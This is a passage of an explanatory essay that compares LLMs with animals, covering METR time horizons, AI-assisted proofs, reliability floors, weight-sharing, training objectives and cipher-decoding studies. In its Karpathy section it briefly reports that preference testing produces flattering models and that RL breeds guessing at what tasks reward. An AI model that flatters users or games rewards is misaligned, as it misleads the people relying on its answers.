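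The analogy between aircraft and birds does help answer Sutton's complaint that LLMs depend on human knowledge. Airliners depend on people for fuel, repairs and runways, and they still fly faster than any bird. This dependence becomes a serious weakness only where those people are absent, such as on an island with no airport.

### Time horizons and mathematics

The best-known measure of how far AI agents have come is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It then has models attempt the same tasks and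 fits a curve to their successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with h = 2 hours and b = 1, the curve gives an 80 per cent chance on half-hour tasks and a 20 per cent chance on eight-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. An AI agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. When METR tested a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

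Progress on this measure has been very fast. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the harder tasks because its previous set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

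METR's time horizons are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount can also represent different gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

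A more important limit is the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people who set the times had little background on each project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. METR also tested models on work that depends more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

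Results from real workplaces are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap may come from the messiness of real work, as Naam argues. So a 27-hour horizon is good evidence that a system can do well-specified software tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can do a whole job.

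Mathematics is the clearest case of AI going beyond what people had managed. In November 2026, after more than 160 years of attempts, mathematicians gained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …, and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, those with a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. This tightly limits how irregular the primes can be, because it implies that the standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a large number x has an error of at most about the square root of x multiplied by a logarithm.

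*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites Alpöge's version of the result, written in the proof-checking language Lean. This version also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to related functions, including those that describe primes with a given last digit. The paper also cites AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for a flowing fluid always have smooth solutions in three dimensions.

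If capability means performance on a task, these results settle which system is more capable at the tasks tested. They provide less evidence about the other measures of capability, and they come from a field where failed attempts matter unusually little. If a system produces a hundred attempts at a proof and Lean rejects 99, the remaining attempt is still a valid proof.

### The ceiling and the floor

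Kelly and colleagues at Google wanted to test the opposite situation, in which every failure matters. They distinguish a model's ceiling, what it can do at least once in several attempts, from its floor, what it does every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions that should be easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues then calculated two probabilities for each family, based on drawing four of the six answers to each question, 16 in all. The ceiling is the probability that at least one of the 16 is right, and the floor is the probability that all of them are.

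The ceiling and floor can be far apart. Suppose a model answers four questions in a family six times each. It gets three of them right every time and the fourth right five times, so 23 of its 24 answers are correct, or 96 per cent. Its ceiling is 100 per cent. Its floor is 33 per cent, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four of its six answers to the fourth question leave out the wrong one.

The actual results were less extreme for the best models. The top five answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their ceilings were all 100 per cent, and their floors averaged 86 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest floor, at 92 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 had a floor of 74 per cent, and the weakest of the 18 models had a floor of 19 per cent despite a ceiling of almost 99 per cent.

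About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. More reasoning helped little. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its floor fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another set of visual questions chosen because people find them easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

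People tended to be less accurate on the types of question where models were more accurate. People were weakest at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. This pattern resembles Moravec's paradox, and it is a problem for any scale that measures difficulty by human effort. METR's time horizon ranks tasks by how long they take people, but a model that can do programming that takes a person a day may still fail to count mugs, which takes a person about a minute.

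The study does not show that people are more reliable than the best models on these questions. Its human participants answered each original question once and were 91 per cent accurate, which is below the top models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues attribute all the misses to human error rather than unclear questions. They did not ask people the variants or repeat any question, so the human floor is unknown. They also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. However, most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the questions were not chosen to target those models' mistakes.

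Whether a system's ceiling or its floor matters more depends on whether anyone can check its answers and how much harm a mistake would do. A mathematician with a proof checker can benefit from a high ceiling, because the checker can pick out a correct proof from many attempts. A self-driving car needs a high floor because it can't choose the best of several attempts at a junction. A squirrel high in a tree also needs a high floor, which may be one reason reliable perception and movement are so widespread among animals. A comparison based only on theorems will therefore make AI look more capable than it is, while one based only on miscounted mugs will make it look much less useful than it is.

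### Copying and pooling

The comparisons so far have been between one system and one animal or person, but a trained model can exist in thousands of copies at once. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers this the main advantage of digital intelligence over biological intelligence.

Hinton's argument starts from the separation of software and hardware. A model's parameters are a list of numbers, and any suitable computer that loads the list can run the same model, so the model can outlast any one computer. But a brain's connections work only with the particular neurons they join. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because what the brain has learned dies with it. Even animals that copy their genes exactly, as aphids do when they give birth without mating, do not pass on to their daughters what they have learned.

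Identical copies can also pool what they learn. In the one-parameter network described earlier, w starts at 1 and the example x = 2, y = 6 gives a slope of −16. Suppose a second copy sees the example x = 1, y = 3, which gives a slope of −4. The copies exchange slopes, average them to get −10, and subtract 0.05 times that average from w, so both move to 1.5. Each has now learned from an example that only the other saw. Developers train large models this way, with many copies working on different parts of the data.

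Copies of a model can share what they learn by exchanging billions or trillions of numbers. Two people cannot do this, because no connection in one brain corresponds exactly to a connection in the other. They have to talk, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries around a hundred bits. Other animals can share even less. A squirrel that has worked out how to get past the guard on a bird feeder can at best let another squirrel watch.

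For now, copies of a model share what they learn mainly during training, because their parameters stay fixed in use. Continual learning would make the advantage Hinton describes much larger, since what one copy learned in use could reach all the others within a day. Developers therefore have a reason to want continual learning even if LLMs can do a great deal without it.

Copying also changes how much training is worthwhile. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Patel's website, treats sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs) as one definition of intelligence, and judges LLMs far worse than people by that standard. It then argues that this may not matter commercially. Nobody would train a person who needed to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer, because that person could work on only one project at a time, but an AI company can spread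 the cost of the same training over billions of sessions.

How a model's training energy compares with a brain's energy use depends on whether it is counted in total or per conversation. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Meta reported that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 6.4 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 4.5 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. That would run about 1,300 brains for 20 years, and many later models have needed more. But if Llama 3's training energy is divided among a billion conversations, each accounts for 4.5 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 13 minutes.

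Running the model uses additional energy. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a brain uses in 43 seconds, although an agent that reasons for hours uses far more. Hinton accepts that brains are much more energy-efficient, but expects digital systems to have the advantage wherever energy is cheap.

Training a model on a skill makes the most economic sense when many people want that skill. If a billion users need help with spreadsheets, the training cost per user is almost zero, but a single office would have to bear the whole cost of training a model on its own habits. Most of what an animal learns in its lifetime is similarly local, such as where it buried its nuts or which neighbour's dog is dangerous.

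One weakness of copies is that they share the same faults. Suppose three advisers each get 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 5 per cent of the time, no better than a single adviser. Similarly, Ireland's potato crop was vulnerable to blight in the 1840s partly because so many farmers grew the same variety.

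*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that identical copies fall somewhere between these cases. When a model's floor was below 100 per cent, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions it got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Voting among copies could fix many of the errors on questions the model sometimes got right, but none on those it always got wrong. Using models from different companies would help less than one might hope, because they often failed on the same variant of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong, and that question accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers.

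## What each is optimised for: survival, prediction and reward

Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, which may be one reason models from different companies fail on the same questions. The argument from different objectives depends on a link like this between what a process optimises and what its products can do. It is hard to test whether that link exists without first defining "objective", because people use the word for three different things.

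### Objectives, learning signals and goals

An objective, as used so far, is the quantity that an optimising process raises or lowers. Learning signals, such as pain, are events inside the resulting system that change how it later behaves. Goals are the outcomes the system acts to bring about.

What evolution selects for, what a learning signal rewards and what a person wants can differ, as they can when someone drinks diet cola. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and those who sought out energy-rich food often did. As a result, sweetness works as a learning signal that makes people want more of whatever they have just tasted. But the drinker's goal may be to enjoy something sweet without taking in any energy.

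| | Squirrel | LLM used as a programming agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of the process that made it | Descendants, relative to rivals | Accurate text prediction, then rewards on tasks |
| Learning signals while it acts | Taste, pain, surprise | None that change its parameters, though error messages change its context |
| Goal at a given moment | Get past the guard on the bird feeder | Make the program pass its tests |

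### Next-token loss and relative fitness

In pretraining, the objective is the next-token loss, which is the error measure introduced earlier, averaged over a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over positions t = 1 to N

where xₜ is the token that actually appears at position t and p is the probability that the network gave it after reading the tokens before it. Suppose that a text has three tokens and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, an average of 1.07. The network gave the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the total loss, 3.22, is minus the logarithm of 0.04. So lowering the loss means making the texts that people really wrote more probable.

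The loss formula does not measure how bad a mistake is. If a text says that a bridge opened in 1932, a network whose top prediction was 1931 has the same loss as one whose top prediction was "banana", provided both gave 1932 the same probability. Every token also has equal weight, so a token that a whole proof depends on counts no more than a comma.

A network trained to predict text gets the lowest loss by matching what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that in 70 per cent of sentences about how much of the brain people use, the writer repeats the myth that they use a tenth, and in the other 30 per cent the writer says that they use all of it. A network that assigns a probability of 70 per cent to the myth and 30 per cent to the truth has an average loss of 0.61 at that point, while one that assigns 10 per cent to the myth and 90 per cent to the truth has a loss of 1.64. In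 practice the network can also use context, such as signs that the text is a neuroscience textbook, so it can learn both the truth and the myth, and which writers tend to repeat each.

A network's loss on a given text depends only on its own predictions, not on how well other networks do. The fitness of the beetles described earlier depends on rivals, predators and the colour of the bark, so the same beetle may do well in one wood and badly in another. Fitness also depends on everything about the beetle, including its legs and immune system.

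Because fitness is relative, selection can make a whole population worse at reproducing. Suppose every plant in a field is a bush that leaves 100 seeds. One plant grows a trunk and shades its neighbours, so it leaves 120 seeds while they leave 90, and trunks begin to spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade each other and put so much energy into wood that each leaves only 70 seeds, even though selection favoured taller plants throughout. Gradient descent on a fixed text has no equivalent, since a small enough step always lowers the average loss unless the slope is already zero.

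### Whether natural selection has an objective

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. If a breeder who likes pale moths lets only the palest ones breed, the gene variants that make moths pale will have high fitness, but the breeder is selecting for colour. Whatever a process selects has the highest fitness by definition. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. In England's sooty industrial districts, birds ate more of the pale peppered moths, and once the air was cleaner they ate more of the dark ones. On this view, natural selection has had a long series of targets, some of them opposites.

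However, the moths' colours did not change at random. Differences in survival came first and determined which colour spread, just as a breeder's taste for pale moths comes first and determines which moths reproduce. No single colour describes what spread in both the sooty woods and the clean ones, but "whatever survives and reproduces here" does.

Shifting targets are also common in reinforcement learning. A Go program that trains against copies of itself may win with a trick only until the copies learn to defend against it. Sotala replies that the program's reward is always for winning, whereas selection on bacteria can reverse. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote can wipe out its neighbours, but once only immune strains are left, making the poison wastes energy and selection favours strains that stop. This seems to be mostly a difference in description, because "winning" covers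 both using the trick and dropping it, just as "reproducing" covers both making the poison and stopping. A clearer difference is that a Go program can search directly for winning positions, while a squirrel can't search for ways to have more descendants.

Sotala's local targets are more useful than fitness for predicting abilities, even if fitness is the better name for what selection tracks. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that rely much less on buried seeds. The need to find seeds can explain this difference, but selection for survival and reproduction cannot, because it applies to both species.

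### Karpathy's two lists of pressures

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes the pressures on animals and LLMs in this more specific way.

| | Pressure | What Karpathy thinks it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Staying alive in a dangerous physical world | A continuous, embodied self that tries to preserve itself |
| Animals | Natural selection | Drives for power, status and reproduction, with ready-made responses such as fear and disgust |
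| Animals | Living among other animals | Understanding of other minds, bonds and alliances |
| Animals | Balancing exploration against what already works | Curiosity, play and models of the world |
| LLMs | Predicting human text | Imitation of any kind of writing |
| LLMs | Reinforcement learning on sets of problems | An urge to guess what the task rewards |
| LLMs | Tests of which version attracts more daily users | Flattery |

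He sometimes writes as if an LLM has goals, when he has only described the objective it is optimised for. He writes that an LLM "deeply craves an upvote", but a company that keeps whichever version its users prefer will end up with a flattering model whether or not the model wants anything.

Karpathy also uses the lists to explain why LLMs are "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and oddly bad at others that look easier. He argues that animals are under much more pressure than LLMs to be generally intelligent because they face many tasks and hostile rivals, and "failing at any task means death". An LLM can fail at a task, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", without that consequence.

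This can't be literally true. If a squirrel performed ten tasks a day, succeeded at each 99.9 per cent of the time and died at its first failure, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving a year. Animals often fail and survive. Most lion hunts, for example, end without a kill, and the lions try again.

The weaker claim that failure usually leaves an animal with fewer descendants is more plausible, but it doesn't imply general intelligence either. An animal only has to do well enough to reproduce in competition with its rivals, and abilities it doesn't need can waste energy. Mexican cavefish descend from fish that could see, but have lost their eyes. Koalas eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves. Pressure to survive makes animals reliable at what they need to do in their surroundings, and versatile only where those needs vary, as they do for rats and crows.

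Animals' abilities are also uneven outside the conditions in which they evolved. Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea at night by heading for the brightest part of the horizon. This works on a dark beach, but near a lit road it leads them inland.

Karpathy's explanation works better for LLMs. Pretraining penalises errors in counting letters, but people rarely write such counts, so these errors add almost nothing to the average loss. Another common explanation, that models receive tokens rather than individual letters, is incomplete, because McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 could correctly spell 99.9 per cent of a thousand words it received as single tokens.

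Public embarrassment may now put some selection pressure on AI models, as death does on animals. To design *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social media posts about models' elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions. At least one model had got each new question wrong by the summer of 2026, but the best models of November rarely missed any. Part of that improvement may come from how the questions were selected, since one wrong answer in several attempts was enough for a question to qualify. But companies also have much more reason to fix failures that millions of people laugh at than ones nobody has noticed.

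### Whether predicting tokens is a goal

Sutton objects to LLMs because he thinks they lack goals. When Patel suggested that an LLM's goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this cannot count as a goal, since a prediction doesn't affect which token arrives or anything else in the world. In pretraining, the text is already complete, so the next token is the same whatever the network predicts, but a chess player's move changes the position the player faces next. Sutton thinks a system without goals is just a "behaving system", not an intelligent one.

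He is right that a network in pretraining does not act to bring about low prediction error. But it does not follow that LLMs have no "ground truth" to check what they say against, as he also told Patel. The actual next token is a definite standard for a prediction about text. It is a poor standard for whether a statement is true, as the brain myth shows, and it is no longer available once people are using the model.

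Sutton also distinguished predicting what to say from predicting what the world will do in response. The distinction is less clear in pretraining, because the training text includes both sides of conversations, as well as experiments and their results. A network that predicts the second speaker's words is predicting a response to the first speaker's. But during pretraining it cannot choose what the first speaker says and see how the response changes.

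Reinforcement learning on tasks removes that limitation, because the reward depends on what the model itself wrote. Sutton conceded to Patel that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, which fits this kind of training, and the same point applies beyond mathematics. A programming agent runs its tests, reads the errors and tries something else until the tests pass. This seems to count as intelligence under McCarthy's goal-based definition, which Sutton favours, even though the agent's parameters are fixed while it works, since a chess program that has stopped learning still plays to win.

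Programming agents differ from animals in who supplies their goals. In Sutton's account, an animal's reward is to gain pleasure and avoid pain, and he would add a reward for understanding its surroundings better. These rewards apply in every situation, so a squirrel in a strange garden needs no instructions. A programming agent usually gets its goal from a person, one task at a time. This is a limitation when nobody is there to set tasks, but a company that wants a program written will probably see it as an advantage.

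### Levels of optimisation

People often make a stronger claim than Sutton's, that an LLM can't really think because it is "just" predicting the next token. The writer Scott Alexander replies in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that this confuses different levels of optimisation. He compares people and AI systems at four levels:

- At the outermost level, evolution shaped the human brain, and companies design AI systems.
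- Within that, people learn largely by predicting what their senses will report next, and LLMs by predicting the next token.
- Both kinds of learning produce a model of the world and ways of reasoning about it.
- Neurons or network parameters carry out the reasoning, using methods that seem strange to us.

Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander argues that an LLM doing the same sum need not be thinking about which tokens tend to follow which. The objective explains why the ability exists, but the ability itself may be ordinary arithmetic.

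His best evidence comes from a task that really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line will break in fixed-width text, which requires keeping track of how many characters the line already contains. Claude represents this count as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions. A single internal quantity that rose with each character would be too imprecise, and a separate one for every possible count would use up too much of the network. Claude then compares the count with the line's width by an operation that amounts to rotating such curves. So even in this task, the network measures a length rather than simply looking up how often a line break follows a particular word.

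This shows that training LLMs to predict tokens does not rule out their being able to reason. It leaves open how well they reason, and Alexander accepts that people and AI will differ in ways that result from what each learned to predict.

His comparison at the second level is less secure. He relies on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections when those predictions are wrong. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone* that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may be a very general prediction engine, but that no one knows what it is learning to do. Even if the theory is right, the brain makes predictions about a world it is acting on, and it does so for life. Sutton thinks LLMs lack both features.

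### Marblestone on reward functions

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have neglected the brain's learning signals. Machine learning tends to use mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next token. He told Patel in December 2025 that he suspects evolution instead built much of its complexity into many specific loss and reward functions, which apply to different parts of the brain and switch on at different stages of development. Together they would act as a curriculum, directing each part towards what it needs to learn.

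One difficulty is that genes cannot specify most of what people come to care about. Marblestone gives the example of being embarrassed on a podcast because he imagines the AI researcher Yann LeCun listening and disagreeing. He draws a possible explanation from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a steering subsystem, which has inborn responses and its own crude senses, and a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and builds a model of the world.

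A fear of spiders could develop like this:

1. Something small and dark scuttles towards a child. The steering subsystem detects it and makes the child flinch, without having any concept of a spider.
2. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just before it.
3. The cortex has meanwhile formed a concept of spiders, which turns out to be a good predictor of flinching.
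4. Later somebody says "There's a spider on your back." The words activate the concept, the concept activates the prediction, and the child is alarmed without having seen anything.

Inborn responses can become attached to ideas that a child learns later. If this is right, a few crude detectors can guide a lot of learning, and they would also take up less space in the genome than detailed knowledge.

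Marblestone and Sutton both put reward at the centre of intelligence but draw different lessons from it. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary", because the same learning method should work whether the reward is winning at chess or getting nuts. Marblestone thinks the brain's particular rewards may explain how it learns so much from so little. His view supports the premise that objectives shape abilities, but it also suggests that LLMs could gain some animal abilities without an animal's body or history, if engineers could identify the right learning signals and build them into training. This is speculation at present, and Marblestone said it was hard to name the exact experiment to do next.

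### The marks that next-word prediction leaves

If objectives shape abilities, we should be able to predict an LLM's weaknesses from its training. McCoy and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would do better when a task is common in that text, and when the right answer is a probable string of words, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

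The main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding a message means moving every letter back by the same number, and the method is the same for every shift and message.

GPT-4 didn't decode shift ciphers as though it had learned a single method. It decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on these three shifts and below 3 per cent on all the others. It decoded one message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

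To test the effect of the answer's probability, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentences. Some came from news articles, and others were improbable jumbles of words. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the probable sentences and 13 per cent of the improbable ones.

Bayes' rule shows why this might happen. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to

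P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose the right answer is a rare word with a prior probability of one in a million, and a common word with a prior probability of one in a thousand looks similar in code. A perfect decoder gives the common word a likelihood of zero, which rules it out however common it is. An imperfect decoder might give the rare word a likelihood of 0.8 and the common one 0.01. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.0000008 for the rare word and 0.00001 for the common one, so the wrong word comes out more than 12 times as probable.

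GPT-4 correctly sorted 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which internet text mentions about 150 times less often. With numbers, it scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending order, which text mentions about equally often. Sorting backwards was therefore not the problem in itself. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same general pattern. They claimed only that improbable cases are harder for LLMs, not impossible, and most of their tests asked for an answer without any reasoning first.

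Reasoning helps, but it did not remove the effect in the next models researchers tested. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time. This raised its average accuracy across all shifts from nearly zero to 32 per cent, but accuracy still varied from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how probable the answer was. When they replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 did the equivalent task almost perfectly, so it could carry out the necessary steps. Its errors increased with the number of places it had to count, as expected if it was working through the alphabet and sometimes slipping. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most counting and is also the most common in text. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was combining memorisation with a noisy form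 of genuine reasoning.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a better test because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. If abilities follow objectives, this added objective should have weakened the effects of training on prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that it weakened them but did not remove them. On their original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. A gap reappeared when they made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with "i". Its accuracy still depended heavily on the answer's probability, ranging on the cipher from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also reasoned for longer when the answer was improbable. It was about as accurate at forming acronyms from the second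 letters of words as from the first, but it used far more reasoning for the second letters.

Better instructions can also reduce the gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that automatically generates instructions for a task. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when counting goes past the end of the alphabet.

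These models are all much weaker than those of late 2026, and the effect on accuracy is probably far smaller now. *Humanity's First Exam* includes 56 questions on applying rules to symbols and on reordering or editing strings, which closely resemble the cipher and sorting tasks. Most of the errors on the test were visual. However, Kelly and colleagues did not compare probable answers with improbable ones, so a current model might still have the bias and correct for it by reasoning longer, as o1 did with acronyms.

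Pretraining also affects what a model can learn from reinforcement learning later. In one common method, the model attempts a problem several times and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight fail, every attempt's reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

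*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a small test of this with a 7-billion-parameter model and one competition mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning quickly brought the model to about 85 per cent accuracy when researchers had first trained it on a correct derivation, but it stalled near 10 per cent when they had not. This is only one problem, and showing a model the solution is an extreme form of help, but the result fits the arithmetic. AlphaZero could start from random play because even games between very weak players usually have a winner, so there were wins to reward from the start. Random tokens almost never form a proof, and a model that starts from human writing gets its first successes much sooner.

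## Whether training is a brute-force search

Brute-force search means generating and testing candidates with little or no guidance about where good ones lie. Reinforcement learning is close to this when every attempt at a problem fails, because the model gets no information about which attempts came closest. But AI training as a whole is not brute-force search, though people sometimes call it that because it uses so much computing power. Neither is evolution, which is sometimes described the same way because mutations are random. This matters to the argument from different objectives, which depends on which designs a search can reach, because a blind search of any realistic size would reach almost nothing useful.

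### Four kinds of search

| Procedure | How it picks the next thing to try | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Goes through all candidates in order, ignoring earlier results | The best candidate, if there is time |
| Mutation with cumulative selection | Makes random changes to whatever has done best so far | A design that improves over generations |
| Gradient descent | Calculates which small change to all parameters reduces the error fastest | A trained network |
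| Search at the moment of use | Looks ahead from the current situation, as a chess program does | One move or answer, from a program that stays the same |

Only enumeration is brute force in the strict sense. A thief who tries every code on a three-digit lock, from 000 to 999, is enumerating and needs at most 1,000 tries.

Nobody could find a good LLM by brute-force search. Even if each of the 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3 model described earlier could take only two values, the number of possible networks would have about 21 billion digits. If each step of gradient descent used 10 million of Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, training went through only 1.5 million networks, one per step, to reach a good one.

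### Dawkins's phrase

The biologist Richard Dawkins compared enumeration with cumulative selection in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. The target phrase was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be any of 27 symbols, so there are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible phrases. A computer that checked a billion phrases a second would need about 4 × 10²³ years to try them all.

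Dawkins's program started with a random phrase and made copies of it with occasional random errors. It kept the copy that most resembled the target, copied that one, and repeated the process. The three runs he described reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations.

A simpler version of the program shows why this is so fast. Each trial changes one randomly chosen character to a random symbol, and the program keeps the change unless it reduces the number of correct characters. If m characters are still wrong, each trial has a m/28 × 1/27, or m/756, chance of correcting one, so the average wait is 756/m trials. The last character takes 756 trials on average and the one before it takes 378. All 28 waits add up to about 3,000 trials.

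Dawkins warned that his example was misleading in one way. The program judged each phrase by its resemblance to a distant target, but natural selection has no target. A mutation spreads if it helps its carriers reproduce now, whatever it might lead to later.

Dawkins's program also rewards every correct letter. If it rewarded only complete words, it would have to find METHINKS by luck, which would take about 280 billion tries on average. If it rewarded only the complete phrase, selection would be no faster than enumeration. The program could also get stuck in a fitness valley if half-finished words scored worse than gibberish. Dawkins showed that cumulative selection is powerful when a series of small improvements leads to the goal, but not every problem has such a series.

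Gradient descent also works only when small improvements are possible. Next-token prediction allows them, since any rise in the right token's probability lowers the loss, but a reward given only for correct proofs provides no signal until the model produces one.

### How selection follows a slope

Natural selection and gradient descent are more closely related than they look. In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how a population's average traits change in one generation:

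Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

- z̄ is the list of average traits, such as leg lengths, and Δz̄ is how much they change.
- W̄ is the population's mean fitness. ∇ ln W̄ is the gradient of its logarithm, which gives the direction in which a change in the average traits would raise mean fitness fastest.
- G is the genetic covariance matrix. It records how much each trait varies for genetic reasons, and how far the traits vary together.

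Suppose that selection on a population of squirrels favours longer hind legs, with a slope of 0.3 per millimetre, and more weakly favours shorter front legs, with a slope of −0.1. Each length has a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because many of the same genes affect both. The average hind leg length then changes by 1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.22 millimetres. The average front leg length changes by 0.8 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.14 millimetres, so front legs also get longer, although selection favours shorter ones.

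G acts like the step size in gradient descent, except that engineers choose the step size, while G depends on the population's existing variation. A trait with no genetic variation can't respond to selection, however steep the slope.

The equation assumes that traits follow a bell curve and that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on the traits of others. The second assumption fails for the plants described earlier, which competed by shading one another. Where both assumptions hold, selection moves a population toward higher fitness without anything calculating the gradient. Buckman makes the same connection in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, and adds that calculating the gradient directly gets the same update vastly more efficiently.

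Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for neural networks. Their procedure works on a single network:

1. Add a small random number to every parameter.
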